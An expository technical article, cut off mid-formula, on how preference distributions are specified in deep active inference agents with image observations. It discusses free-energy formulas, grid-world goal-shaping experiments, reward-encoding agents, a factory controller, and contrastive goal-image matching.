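# Specifying preference distributions in deep active inference agents with high-dimensional observations

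## Active inference and the preference distribution

Active inference is a framework for describing and building agents. An active inference agent perceives by fitting a probabilistic model to its observations, and acts to bring about outcomes that its designer has set it to expect. The framework grew out of theoretical neuroscience, chiefly the work of Karl Friston, and researchers have since applied it to robotics and machine learning. Where a reinforcement learning agent has a reward function, an active inference agent has a preference distribution, $P^*$, which is a probability distribution over the observations it should receive or the states it should be in.

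In a small artificial world, $P^*$ is a short list of numbers. Nobody can write such a list for an agent with a camera, and the substitutes people have tried vary widely. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) notes that reviews have covered the framework's mathematics at length but largely passed over how to specify the preferences. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of neural-network versions, calls the problem unresolved for many practical applications.

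### The loop and the world model

The agent cannot directly observe the environment's state. It receives an observation, such as a camera frame, and updates its belief about which state produced it. It then predicts what would follow from various sequences of actions, carries out an action from a promising sequence, and receives the next frame. (Active inference papers usually call a sequence of actions a "policy", which in reinforcement learning means a rule that maps states to actions.) *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes three ways the agent can reduce a mismatch between its predictions and observations: it can change its beliefs (perception), change the parameters of its model (learning), or change the world by acting.

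All of this rests on the world model, which many papers call the generative model. In a small discrete world it consists of two arrays of probabilities. One holds the chance of each observation in each state, the other the chance of each next state given the present state and an action. Deep active inference replaces the arrays with neural networks, normally three of them:

- The encoder takes in an observation and puts out a distribution over the latent state, a vector far smaller than the image, which stands for the current situation. Most systems use a Gaussian here.
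- The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
- The decoder turns a latent state back into a predicted observation.

During planning, the encoder has no future images to encode, so the dynamics model predicts future latent states from the current one. The decoder can then render what the camera would show. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes a robot controller that works this way, with the encoder, dynamics model and decoder trained together.

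Latent states are not guaranteed to match the real states of the environment, as Mazzaglia and colleagues point out, and this causes problems later. Latent states serve to explain the observations, and two agents in the same room can organise them differently. The coordinates of the latent vector also have no labels such as "gripper open".

### Variational free energy: fitting the model

Ideally, training would make the observations the agent actually received as probable as possible under its model, which is the same as minimising their surprise, $-\log p(o)$. Computing the surprise means summing over every state that might have produced the observation, and *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) gives the usual verdict that this sum is intractable in general. So the agent minimises an upper bound on surprise, the variational free energy:

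$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\,]}_{\text{complexity}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}[\log p(o \mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the belief about the state before the observation arrives (from the dynamics model), $q(s)$ is the belief after it arrives (from the encoder), and $p(o \mid s)$ comes from the decoder. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The complexity term penalizes the agent for revising its belief, and the accuracy term rewards it for a belief that explains the observation well. In machine learning, $F$ is known as the negative evidence lower bound, the loss of a variational autoencoder.

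$P^*$ appears nowhere in this formula. A world model can be excellent and the agent that owns it can still have no goal.

### Expected free energy: choosing what to do

The goal comes in when the agent compares policies. For each policy $\pi$ it predicts the observations that would follow, $q(o \mid \pi)$, and computes a score called the expected free energy, $G$. Policies with a lower score are more likely to guide the agent's actions. Papers write $G$ in two ways. The first is risk plus ambiguity:

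$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^*(o)\,]}_{\text{risk}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[\mathrm{H}[p(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the distance between the distribution the agent predicts and the preference distribution its designer specified. Ambiguity is the average entropy, or unpredictability, of the observations once the state is known. It is high where the sensors are unreliable.

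The other form separates the goal from curiosity:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}[\log P^*(o)]}_{\text{extrinsic value}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\,]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Extrinsic value, also called pragmatic value, is the expected log probability of the predicted outcomes under $P^*$. Epistemic value is the information the agent expects to gain about the state. Mazzaglia and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to handle objects in a dark room and first looks for the light switch. Many systems add a term, usually called novelty, for information about the model's parameters. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) has one novelty term for the observation probabilities and another for the transition probabilities.

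The two forms are equal if the predictions are exact. Risk equals the negated extrinsic value minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Epistemic value, the information that observations carry about states, equals that same entropy minus ambiguity. Risk and extrinsic value both measure agreement with the goal, but for a given extrinsic value, risk is lower when the predictions are more spread out.

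The difference can be seen in a three-by-three grid used by Torresan and colleagues. The agent starts at the top left, should end at the bottom right, and always observes which cell it is in, so ambiguity is zero. Suppose that $P^*$ puts 0.92 on the goal cell and 0.01 on each of the other eight. The scores for a single time step, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), are as follows.

| Where the agent predicts it will be | Risk | Extrinsic value | Epistemic value | $G$ |
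|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly the goal cell | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Certainly some other cell | 4.61 | −4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Any of the nine, equally likely | 1.91 | −4.10 | 2.20 | 1.91 |

An agent with no idea where it will end up scores much better than one that knows it will be in the wrong cell. Over several steps, this can make the agent favor a route it knows nothing about over one it knows is correct. The goal is four moves away, so even a perfect route spends three steps in the wrong cells. If the same $P^*$ applies at every step, the total divergence from $P^*$ is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, about 13.9 nats, for the correct route, but only 4 × 1.91, about 7.6 nats, for the unknown one.

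Something close to this happened when Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. Agents with one fixed target came to rate some policies that missed the goal above policies that reached it, because they had seldom tried the policies that missed and made only vague predictions for them. Around episode 50, the share of these agents that reached the goal fell sharply before recovering. Agents with a sharply peaked target for each time step, tracing a path across the grid, all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, though they learned less about the rest of the grid. I read this as a warning about how $P^*$ interacts with the rest of the formula.

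 The target named the right cell throughout, and the trouble came from how the risk term scored the steps on the way there.

### A target is not a prediction

Active inference papers often call $P^*$ the "prior preference", or just the prior, and write it $P(o)$. This is confusing because the world model already uses $P(o)$ for the marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gives to an observation, averaged over all states. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) argue that the two distributions are different and that the preferences are not part of the generative model. The plainest reason, given in the paper's first version (2024), is that preferences normally stay fixed during a run while the model's predictions change with each new observation, so one symbol cannot stand for both.

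Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a bin. At the start, it correctly predicts that the cup will stay on the table if it does nothing. Its target distribution puts nearly all the probability on the cup being in the bin. Neither distribution is mistaken, and the gap between them drives the robot to act.

The confusion can also lead to errors in derivations. Champion and colleagues show that if a derivation assumes the target and the model share both the distribution of observations given states and the distribution of states given observations, then the agent's prior over states must equal its preferred distribution over states, so it could prefer only what it already expected. They find this error in older presentations and say that recent ones avoid it. They use the terms "forecast distribution" and "target distribution" to keep the two separate. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026),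 in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, also give the preferences their own symbol, even though they combine planning and perception in a single free energy.

In neural agents, the dynamics model's prediction of the next latent state is also called a prior. The literature is easier to follow if one calls $P^*$ the "target" and anything the world model produces a "prediction".

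### Where the target can sit

The most direct choice is to define $P^*$ over observations. The designer then needs only snapshots of the environment in the desired condition and no knowledge of the agent's internals. But Mazzaglia and colleagues found that implementations rarely did this, because high-dimensional observations are hard to match.

With a target over latent states, the risk term compares two distributions over a short vector instead of over pixels, but the target is hard to specify. Champion and colleagues regard state preferences as mathematically safer, yet concede that a learned latent space may be entangled and hard to interpret, in which case it would be unclear which vector means "cup in bin". A common workaround is to photograph the desired outcome and encode the photo. The target then depends on what the encoder keeps, so if the encoder discards the cup's colour, the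 target cannot specify a red cup.

A designer who wants to set target distributions over both states and observations cannot choose them independently. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two possible observations, where the first observation appears 60% of the time in one state and 40% in the other. If the target is for that observation to appear 80% of the time, no mixture of the states can achieve it, because solving for the state probabilities gives 2 and −1. Agents that use only one kind of target avoid this problem.

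The remaining option is to treat a reward signal as part of the observation. The agent receives an image and a number, and $P^*$ favours high values of the number. According to Torresan and colleagues, researchers commonly do this when scaling active inference to standard reinforcement learning environments. It is convenient and fits the mathematics, since *Active Inference with People* (2026) shows that $\log P^*$ can be read as a reward function. But whoever designs the reward must still specify the goal, and Mazzaglia and colleagues judge that the approach works well only in well-engineered environments.

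### From nine cells to 4,096 pixels

In the grid, $P^*$ is a table of nine probabilities that sum to one. A designer can fill it in by hand, check every entry, and correct any that seem wrong. Torresan and colleagues made "soft" versions by setting each cell's probability according to its distance from the goal, and a reader can check the result at a glance.

A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, can take about $10^{9864}$ different values. Storing a probability for each one is impossible, and deciding which images count as success would be harder still, because the cup in the bin looks different as the lighting and the position of the robot's arm change. The designer therefore uses a formula or a trained network that assigns a probability to any image on demand. This includes images the designer never thought about, some of which may get high probabilities.

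Four questions therefore apply to every system: who supplies the target, in what space the agent scores it, what data shape it, and what unintended outcome could also score well. For the grid, the first three are easy to answer. The researchers wrote the target, the agent scores it over cells, and no data shape it. The fourth took more work, even with only nine states and 256 possible policies. Torresan and colleagues had to break the scores down policy by policy to find that unfamiliar routes were scoring better than correct ones.

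## Hand-written targets in an image-sorting agent

Fountas, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, built one of the first active inference agents to plan from images. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, still ranked it as the most ambitious and complete system of its kind. The agent learns how its world works from images, but the researchers set its goal, $P^*$, using the reward that the simulator already computed for each task.

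### Four networks and a search tree

The agent has a standard encoder, dynamics model and decoder, with a latent state of ten numbers. A fourth network, which Fountas and colleagues call "habitual", takes a latent state and outputs a probability for each action. It learns to copy the planner's earlier actions, so it gives a quick estimate of what the planner would choose.

For each future time step $\tau$ of a policy $\pi$, the planner computes an expected free energy with three terms. In the notation used so far:

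$$G(\pi,\tau) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P^*(o_\tau)\big] \; - \; I(s_\tau; o_\tau) \; - \; I(\theta; o_\tau \mid s_\tau)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the extrinsic value with its sign reversed, the second is the epistemic value, and the third is the novelty term, where $\theta$ denotes the network parameters.

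The program estimates all this by sampling. It first samples a version of the networks using dropout, which switches off random units on each pass, so that outputs vary between passes where the networks' predictions are uncertain. It then samples a latent state from the dynamics model and an image from the decoder, and evaluates $\log P^*$ for that image. The two information terms take more passes, but they reduce to entropies of Gaussians and of independent pixels, which have standard formulas.

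Champion and colleagues found weak points in the derivation of the information terms. The derivation drops the dependence of states on parameters in two places without proof, and it treats $\theta$ as a random variable during planning but as a fixed set of numbers during training. They give a simpler derivation of the second term that needs neither assumption. The first term, which contains $P^*$, is unaffected.

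Scoring every policy is out of the question, since four actions over ten moves already make about a million sequences. The agent uses Monte-Carlo tree search instead, a method known from game-playing programs. Each loop of the search starts at the current latent state, follows a branch of imagined actions, adds a new step at the end, scores it, and passes the score back to every node along the branch. At a node the search favours actions with a high value of

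$$-\bar{G}(s,a) + c\,\frac{Q(a \mid s)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average expected free energy found so far for action $a$, $Q$ is the habitual network's probability for it, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant (1 in both tasks). An action therefore gets attention if it has scored well, or if habit suggests it and the search has seldom looked. At the end, the agent draws its actual move with probabilities proportional to the visit counts.

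The search runs for at most 300 loops in the sorting task and 100 in the navigation task. It can stop early when one action's share of the visits exceeds an even split by more than a set threshold. Sorting went best with a threshold of about 0.8. That is odd because, with four actions, an even split is 0.25 and no action's share can exceed that by more than 0.75. If the code follows the published rule, the search never stopped early at that setting, so the best sorter always ran all 300 loops.

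### The reward in the top pixels

The sorting task uses images from dSprites, a public dataset of squares, ellipses and hearts in various sizes, rotations and positions. The agent gets one shape at a time and can move it up, down, left or right. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the simulator gives a reward between −1 and 1 that depends on the kind of shape and where it crossed. In the version that Champion and colleagues describe, squares belong in the bottom left corner, and ellipses and hearts in the bottom right.

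The navigation task takes place in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena. The agent receives colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and can move forward, turn left or turn right. It gets positive reward for green objects and negative reward for red ones.

In both tasks, Fountas and colleagues set $\log P^*(o)$ to the reward from the environment. According to a figure caption in the supplement to the paper's first version, the top pixels of each image in the sorting task encode the reward. The decoder learns to generate those pixels along with the shape, so every imagined image includes a predicted reward that the planner can use directly.

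The target is $P^*(o) = e^{r(o)}/Z$, where $r(o)$ is the reward shown in the image and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The agent does not need to compute $Z$, because it adds the same amount to the score of every policy of the same length. An image showing a reward of 1 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable under this target as an image showing −1. Images that show the same reward have the same probability, whatever the shape's size or orientation. The designers could thus define a distribution over an enormous number of images without considering any individually.

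They justify this by noting that active inference doesn't distinguish reward from other observations, and that some observations are more desirable for a given task, such as green in Animal-AI. This is formally sound, and a later section covers the proof that a log preference acts as a reward. But somebody still had to decide that hearts go to the right and write a reward function that uses the true shape and position from inside the simulator.

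In the navigation task, the designers' knowledge of the goal also shaped the training data. Training the agent on its own experience took eight days, while training on data collected beforehand took nine hours, so the main results use the pre-collected data. Fountas and colleagues collected it with a simple rule that moved the agent towards the greenest pixels. The world model therefore learned mainly from journeys that already headed for the reward. This makes it harder to tell how much of the agent's later goal-seeking came from planning with $P^*$ and how much from the world model being most accurate for approaches to green objects.

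This kind of target cannot guide behaviour until the decoder can predict the reward. Early in training, the sorting agent had no concept of reward and planned to move the shape off the screen by whichever path led soonest to the next round. After 700 learning iterations, each of 1,000 optimisation steps, it planned routes to where the shape belonged. The planner favours imagined images with a high reward in their top pixels, so if the decoder draws a high reward where the simulator would give none, the planner will pursue it. Fountas and colleagues report no such failure, and in a simulator the real reward soon corrects the prediction. Still, such errors could let an unintended outcome score well, a problem related to reward hacking, which a later section covers.

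In the supplement, Fountas and colleagues also varied one latent number at a time and looked at the images the decoder produced. One of the ten numbers encoded the reward and another the kind of shape. They attribute this separation partly to a mechanism that makes the dynamics model less certain while the habitual network's output still differs from the planner's, and more certain as the two converge. Agents with this mechanism had latent numbers that were more nearly independent than those of an otherwise similar agent without it.

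### Reward with and without curiosity

If $P^*$ is only the reward, any advantage of active inference must come from the other two terms. Fountas and colleagues tested this in the sorting task with four agents that shared the same $P^*$. The baseline used only the extrinsic term, so it maximised reward. The second agent added information about states, the third added information about both states and parameters, and the fourth used information about states with the reward reduced. All four looked only one step ahead in this comparison.

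The paper reports its results as learning curves, without numerical scores. All four agents collected similar amounts of reward. Those with information terms visited more positions per round and predicted reward better than the baseline, but all four predicted the image about equally well, both immediately and five transitions ahead. The agents that predicted reward best also had the most cleanly separated latent numbers, which the researchers suggest as a possible cause. Better reward prediction did not lead to more reward, at least in a task this simple and with so little lookahead.

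The agent with the reward turned down shows that a designer who borrows a reward function for $P^*$ must also decide how much reward counts as equal to one nat of information. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change how a pure reward-maximiser ranks its actions, but in an active inference agent it gives the goal ten times as much weight against the information terms, which have their own scale in nats. The reward function was not designed to set this weighting.

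Fountas and colleagues also compared the full agent with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms in Animal-AI, each run at default settings for two million learning iterations. The agent did considerably better than two (DQN and A2C) and about as well as the third (PPO2), with less variation between training runs. They present the comparison as an illustration and warn against reading it as a benchmark. They also concede that it is unclear whether the full expected free energy has a significant advantage over the extrinsic term alone when the aim is to maximise reward. They called this a limitation in the first version of the paper.

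Champion and colleagues got a more negative result with their own agents, since only those that maximised reward solved the sorting task. They built the agents in stages, starting with an encoder and decoder, then adding a dynamics model, a "critic" network that scores actions, and finally a policy network. They trained each agent for 500,000 iterations. For the last two stages, they tried five definitions of the expected free energy and three ways of choosing actions.

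They compared two agents with a critic, identical except that one had an epistemic term. That agent kept moving the shape down. They attributed this to the epistemic term, which, as implemented, favoured a small divergence between what the dynamics model predicted and what the encoder then inferred. By always choosing "down", the agent learned to predict the effects of "down" well, and the divergence shrank. "Down" was also the best single action to repeat, because its average reward was zero while every other action had a negative average.

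This is the reverse of curiosity, since the usual epistemic value favours large changes in belief. Champion and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question what form the epistemic term should take in deep agents. They confirm that the 2020 agent solves the task, and it plans with a tree search instead of a critic, so their result does not refute it. But both studies used the same kind of hand-written goal, and nothing added to that goal made the agents collect more reward in either study.

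### Clamping a latent dimension

An older design, which Kai Ueltzhöffer published in 2018 and Champion and colleagues reviewed alongside the others, uses no reward signal. Its task is MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent observes the car's horizontal position and its own last action. It learns a policy that minimises the variational free energy summed over the whole run and does not use expected free energy, so the preference has to enter through the world model.

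Ueltzhöffer reserved the first latent number for this purpose. In the dynamics model's prediction, he fixed the mean of that number at the target position and gave it a small variance. In the encoder's output, he fixed the mean of the same number at the position the car actually occupied, again with a small variance. The gap between the two then counts towards the complexity term of the variational free energy. If both variances equal $\sigma^2$, the contribution of the first latent number is

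$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(x - x^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $x$ is the car's position and $x^*$ the target. With $\sigma = 0.1$, to pick a value for illustration, a car half a unit from the target pays 12.5 nats at every step, and a car a tenth of a unit away pays 0.5. The agent cannot reduce this penalty by learning a better model or revising its beliefs, because the designer has fixed both sides of the comparison. It can only move the car.

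In this dimension the dynamics model always "predicts" that the car will be at the target, however far away it is. The design therefore merges the two distributions that the previous section kept separate. Champion and colleagues have no objection to this merging, since a designer may define the world model however they like, but they object to fixing the encoder's output. The encoder is supposed to approximate the correct belief about the state given the observation, and overriding part of its output probably moves it further from that belief.

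They then raise two objections to writing preferences into the latent space by hand. The designer must modify the model for each new environment, because preferences differ between environments, and in some environments nobody knows what to write. Their example of the second problem is Pac-Man, where the player has to eat all the dots while avoiding the ghosts. An agent that receives only an image has no direct access to the position of Pac-Man or of any ghost, so the designer has no number to set as the target.

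The first objection is mostly about convenience. Every agent needs a new goal for a new task, although with a reward signal the designer can set one without changing the networks. The second objection is more serious. Writing the goal by hand works in MountainCar because the goal is a single value of a quantity that the agent already observes, and the designer knows which quantity that is. The image-sorting agent is closer to the usual case. It developed a latent number for the kind of shape, but the researchers found out which one by inspecting the trained network, and another training run could put it elsewhere. A designer who wanted to fix that number at "heart" would have to train the model first, search for the number, and hope that further training did not move it.

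### Hard goals, soft goals and goal shaping

The best evidence on how the form of the target affects behaviour comes from the three-by-three grid of Torresan and colleagues, which the previous section used to explain risk. They varied the target in two ways and kept everything else the same, whereas neither of the two agents described above was built to study this question.

A **hard goal** puts nearly all the probability on one state. A **soft goal** spreads it over several states, and in this experiment cells more moves away from the goal got less probability. **Goal shaping** gives the agent a different target for each time step, so that the targets trace a path of intermediate goals. Without it, the agent has the same target at every step. These two choices give four kinds of agent.

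Each episode had five time steps, so an agent could make four moves. Of the 256 possible policies, six reach the opposite corner, each with two moves down and two to the right in a different order. The agents had to learn what their actions did. The table shows how the ten agents of each kind performed over the 200 episodes.

| Target | How often the agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten in every episode from the eighth on |
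| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn; below 100% in several episodes even after the seventeenth |
| Hard, without shaping | Sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes; at the goal 14.2% of the time |
| Soft, without shaping | A deeper drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes; at the goal 15% of the time |

The last two percentages look very low beside the others. They probably measure the share of time steps spent at the goal, since the researchers refer to heat maps for them. The goal is four moves from the start, so even a perfect agent spends only 20% of its time steps there. If so, 15% and 14.2% correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. This is a small gap between groups of ten agents, and Torresan and colleagues call the advantage of soft goals marginal.

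The agents without shaping did this well only because of how they turned scores into moves. Some unfamiliar policies scored well, so an agent that followed its top-rated policy would often have gone wrong. These agents added up the probabilities of all the policies that called for a given move and took the move with the highest total. The six correct policies consist entirely of moves down and to the right, so their probabilities accumulated on those two moves, while those of the bad policies were scattered. This way of choosing moves can therefore mask flaws in how the target scores policies.

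Torresan and colleagues suggest that softening the target limits the undeserved credit that unfamiliar policies receive. The arithmetic supports this only for some soft targets. Suppose that the probability of a cell falls by a factor of $e^{\beta}$ with each move away from the goal. Take a correct route that the agent knows well, and compare it with a route about which it knows nothing, so that all nine cells seem equally likely at every step. Summed over four steps, the risk of the unknown route is lower by

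$$4\ln 9 - 2\beta \approx 8.8 - 2\beta \ \text{nats}$$

For $\beta = 1$ the unknown route is ahead by 6.8 nats, compared with about 6.3 under the previous section's hard target, which put 0.92 on the goal. A gently sloping target can therefore make the problem slightly worse. A steeper slope helps because it rewards the correct route for getting closer to the goal, and the correct route is ahead once $\beta$ exceeds about 4.4. This is a worst case, since agents are seldom totally ignorant of a route, but it fits the deeper drop near episode 50 for the agents with soft goals. Whether the target rewards progress seems to matter more than how widely it spreads its probability.

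The agents with hard goals and shaping learned less about the grid because they settled on a single route and repeated it. The agents without shaping eventually found all six routes and learned the effects of actions more widely. Torresan and colleagues think this might make these agents more robust if something blocked a route, but did not test it. They also point out that specifying a whole trajectory is often infeasible in more complex environments. Specifying one in the grid takes one cell per time step, but for a camera it would take something like a film of the task done correctly.

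They draw a parallel with reinforcement learning that applies directly to the deep agents. Soft and hard goals correspond to dense and sparse rewards, and goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, which rewards intermediate progress. An agent that adopts an environment's reward also inherits these properties, whether or not its designer considered them. The sorting agent, for example, has no shaping, because it receives a reward only when a shape crosses the bottom edge.

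It is unknown how far the grid results apply to such agents. Torresan and colleagues studied targets over states in an environment with nine states, and left targets over observations and deep agents that learn in high-dimensional environments to future work. In a grid, an intermediate goal is a cell that the agent can identify with certainty, whereas a deep agent would have to recognise the goal through an encoder that may be wrong.

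### A factory controller from 2025

*Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) extends the 2020 design to a problem with long delays. It simulates a workstation in a car factory where six identical machines draw parts from a buffer that holds up to ten. The agent switches machines on and off to save energy without losing much production. Parts arrive and machines break down at random, so a single decision has little visible effect, and performance becomes clear only over hours.

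A policy network replaces the tree search and chooses the actions. The dynamics model uses a description of that network to predict the situation hundreds of steps later in a single jump (300 in the main experiment). Since the whole chain is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in the policy network would alter the expected free energy and adjust the network accordingly. The expected free energy has the same three terms as in 2020.

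The designers wrote the preference by hand. A function $\Psi$ maps a predicted observation to a score between 0 and 1, and $-\log \Psi$ takes the place of $-\log P^*$. The score has a production term, which is the current output divided by the maximum possible output, and an energy term, which is 1 minus consumption divided by peak consumption. Both are averages over the past eight hours. The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum:

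$$R = \phi\, R_{\text{production}} + (1-\phi)\, R_{\text{energy}}$$

Designers usually set $\phi$ close to 1 to protect production. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues noticed that this formula can give a high score to a controller that saves almost no energy. Some numbers show how bad this can get. With $\phi = 0.95$ and every machine left on, the production term is 1 and the energy term is near 0, so the score is 0.95. A controller that gave up 2.6% of production to save 12.5% of the energy would score about 0.93. The formula would rank a useful controller below no control at all. They replaced the sum with a product:

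$$R = R_{\text{production}} \cdot \sigma(c_r R_{\text{energy}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $c_r$ sets the sensitivity to energy savings. Leaving everything on now scores 0.5. With $c_r = 5$, again only for illustration, the useful controller scores about 0.63. This is a specification problem that somebody caught and repaired by thinking about a formula with two terms. The repair was possible because the formula was short enough to check.

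The agent then receives the score in the same way as in 2020. Each observation contains the state of the buffer, the state of each machine, and the preference scores for production, energy and the combination. The decoder learns to predict all of these. In the training loss, the designers gave the preference scores, which encode the goal, a weight of 4/7, compared with 2/7 for the buffer and 1/7 for the machines.

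The trained agent ran for a simulated month and was compared with DQN agents from earlier work on the same system. Production loss and energy saving are measured relative to leaving every machine on.

| Agent | Production loss | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, $\phi = 0.93$ | 4.82% | 10.87% |
| DQN, $\phi = 0.94$ | 3.34% | 9.92% |
| Active inference agent | 2.59% | 12.49% |
| DQN, $\phi = 0.95$ | 1.27% | 7.00% |
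| DQN, $\phi = 0.99$ | 0.40% | 2.46% |

The active inference agent beats the first two DQN agents on both measures. The DQN agents with a higher $\phi$ lose less production but save less energy, so which agent is better depends on how much a factory values each. The DQN agents also had a different reward formula, with a production average that ran from the start of the interaction and an energy term based on the difference between consecutive steps. Part of the active inference agent's advantage may therefore come from its better-designed score rather than from active inference. Training a DQN agent on the new score would separate the two effects.

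The paper's abstract claims effective control "without handcrafted rewards", which is hard to reconcile with its appendix. The appendix introduces the formula as a "preference or reward function" and explains how the designers adjusted it, so the goal is as handmade as any reward. The agent does avoid a separate reward channel and a sum of discounted future rewards, since it evaluates the predicted situation at the end of the horizon.

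This agent follows the 2020 practice almost unchanged. The designers wrote a new score instead of using the simulator's, but they still computed a number from quantities they could measure, put it in the observation, and had the agent prefer high values. This is only one agent, but it fits the common practice that Torresan and colleagues describe. The method requires some way to compute the number. The dSprites simulator records the shape and position of every object, and a factory has part counters and electricity meters, but a robot that has to put a cup in a bin using only a camera has no such instrument.

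## Goal images and contrastive matching

If a robot has only a camera, the designer can put the cup in the bin by hand, photograph it with that camera, and give the agent the photo as a goal image. The designer then doesn't have to write a reward function or install another sensor. But $P^*$ must assign a probability to every image the agent might predict, and the designer has supplied only one image. The rest of the distribution comes from a rule for measuring how far other images are from the goal image, and a poor rule can make the agent prefer a failure to a success.

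### Measuring distance in pixels

The simplest rule treats every pixel separately and gives it a Gaussian centred on its value in the goal image. If $g_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the goal image, $o_i$ its value in a predicted image, and $\sigma$ a standard deviation shared by all pixels, then

$$-\log P^*(o) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (o_i - g_i)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The negative log preference is thus a scaled squared distance between the two images. Like the scale of a reward, $\sigma$ only sets the goal's weight relative to epistemic value.

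Suppose the observations are greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The goal image shows a white 5 by 5 pixel object on a black background. The penalties below assume $\sigma = 1$.

| Predicted image | Squared distance | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Object one pixel to the side | 10 | 5 |
| Object missing | 25 | 12.5 |
| Object in the wrong place, with no overlap | 50 | 25 |
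| Object in the right place, background brighter by 0.15 | 91.6 | 45.8 |

An object in the wrong place makes 50 pixels wrong by a full unit, 25 where it should be and 25 where it is, for a total squared error of 50. The brighter background makes each of the 4,071 background pixels wrong by only 0.15, but their total squared error is $4{,}071 \times 0.15^2 \approx 91.6$. The agent therefore prefers the misplaced object, which is about a billion times as probable under $P^*$ (a difference of 20.8 nats). Any brightening above about 0.11, which switching on a lamp could cause, is enough to reverse the order.

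The table shows two other problems. The penalty for a missing object is half that for a misplaced one, so an agent that cannot get the object to the right place scores better by pushing it out of view. The penalty also stops growing once the object no longer overlaps its target position. It is 50 at both six and forty pixels away, so the score doesn't indicate which way to push.

A Laplace distribution, which penalises absolute instead of squared differences, makes the lighting problem worse. The penalty for the misplaced object is still 50, but the penalty for the brighter background is now about 611. A brightness change of four grey levels out of 256 would be enough to cancel the benefit of putting the object in the right place.

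The decoder has a related weakness because it is usually trained under the same assumption of independent Gaussian pixels, which makes its loss a squared pixel distance too. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn in their 2022 survey that such a model can ignore small but important features while using much of its capacity on details such as the exact texture of a wall. If the decoder never learns to reproduce the cup, the agent cannot predict an image that matches the photo, however good the photo is.

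### Matching images instead of drawing them

In *Contrastive Active Inference*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021) removed the decoder. They argued that pixels carry no information about meaning, and that the pixel distance between two images can differ greatly from the number of actions needed to get from one to the other. If the goal is behind a door, the view in front of the door looks nothing like the goal image, although the agent only has to open the door.

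Their world model keeps the encoder and the dynamics model but replaces the decoder with a score function $f(o,s)$. One small network turns the encoder's image features into a vector $h(o)$, another turns the latent state into a vector $g(s)$, and the score is their dot product. Contrastive training raises the score of each state with its own image and lowers its score with other images, which serve as negative examples.

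The loss comes from the variational free energy. Adding $\log p(o)$, which does not depend on the model, turns the accuracy term into the mutual information between states and observations. That quantity is hard to compute, so the researchers replace it with a lower bound that needs only samples:

$$F_{\mathrm{NCE}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(s\mid o)\,\|\,p(s)\,] - \mathbb{E}[f(o,s)] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_j,s)}\Big]$$

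The first term is the usual complexity term. The second rewards a high score for the true pair, and the third penalises high scores for the $K$ sampled images. NCE stands for noise contrastive estimation, the general technique the bound is based on.

The negative examples come from the training batch. With $B$ episodes of $L$ steps each, every state gets $L-1$ negatives from other moments of its own episode and $(B-1)L$ from other episodes. In the robot-arm task described below, $B$ and $L$ are both 30, which gives 29 negatives from the same episode and 870 from others. Images from one episode often share lighting and scenery, so the model has to tell them apart by what changed over time, such as the pose of the arm. It can tell images from other episodes apart by anything that differs between episodes, including details irrelevant to the task.

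When the true image is one of the $K$ candidates, the estimate of mutual information cannot exceed $\log K$, which is about 6.8 nats for 900 candidates. Once each state identifies its own image with near certainty, the contrastive terms provide almost no training signal for encoding more information. A colour photograph contains far more than 6.8 nats of information, so most of its detail can be lost without raising the loss.

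### The goal image in the objective for action

An agent with a decoder would predict future images and score them under $P^*$. The contrastive agent starts from the preferred image $\tilde{o}$ and asks how well each imagined state matches it:

$$G_{\mathrm{NCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{o},s)] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_j,s)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{H}[q(a\mid s)]\big]$$

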